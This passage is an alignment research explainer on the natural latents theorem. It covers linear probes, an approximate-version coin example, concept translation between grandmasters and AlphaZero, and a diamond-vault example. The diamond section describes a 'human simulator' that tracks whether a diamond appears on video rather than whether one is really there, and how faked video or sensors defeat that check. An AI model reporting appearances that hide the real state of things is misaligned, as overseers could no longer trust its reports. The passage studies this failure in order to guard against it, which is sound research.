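Bob's number determines the colour, as the theorem requires. But a linear probe cannot recover the colour from it, because no threshold on a linear function can separate 0 and 3 from 1 and 2. The second token in the onion representation has the same problem. If Bob used one coordinate for colour and another for sharpness, a linear probe could easily recover the colour. The theorem applies equally to both codes, so any reason to expect a linear one must come from how networks learn.

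Exact natural latents are rare, but the theorem also has an approximate version. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate it with a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Someone tosses the coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always shows which side was more common in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the more common side in the first batch to within about 0.12 bits.

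The theorem assumes that both agents make the same predictions, which is false in the cases that matter most here. Grandmasters predict the course of a game less well than AlphaZero because they lack some of its concepts, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that those concepts have counterparts in the grandmasters' ontology. It gives more support to translation from human concepts into the AI's. If a human concept is a natural latent over things that people already predict as well as the AI does, the AI should have it too.

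The choice of the two parts is also crucial. In the diamond example, suppose the two parts are the first and second halves of the video. Either half reveals whether the video shows a diamond, but if a fake is perfect, neither reveals whether there really is one. The theorem therefore guarantees a translation for the appearance of a diamond, which is what a human simulator would use. If fakes are rare, the diamond's actual presence is also approximately a natural latent, but the approximation can fail in exactly the cases that worry us, when the video is fake. A better choice would be the video and a scale under the diamond. If a thief fakes only the video, the scale no longer reveals what the video shows, so the best candidate for what the two have in common is the diamond itself. A thief who fakes both would still defeat this method.
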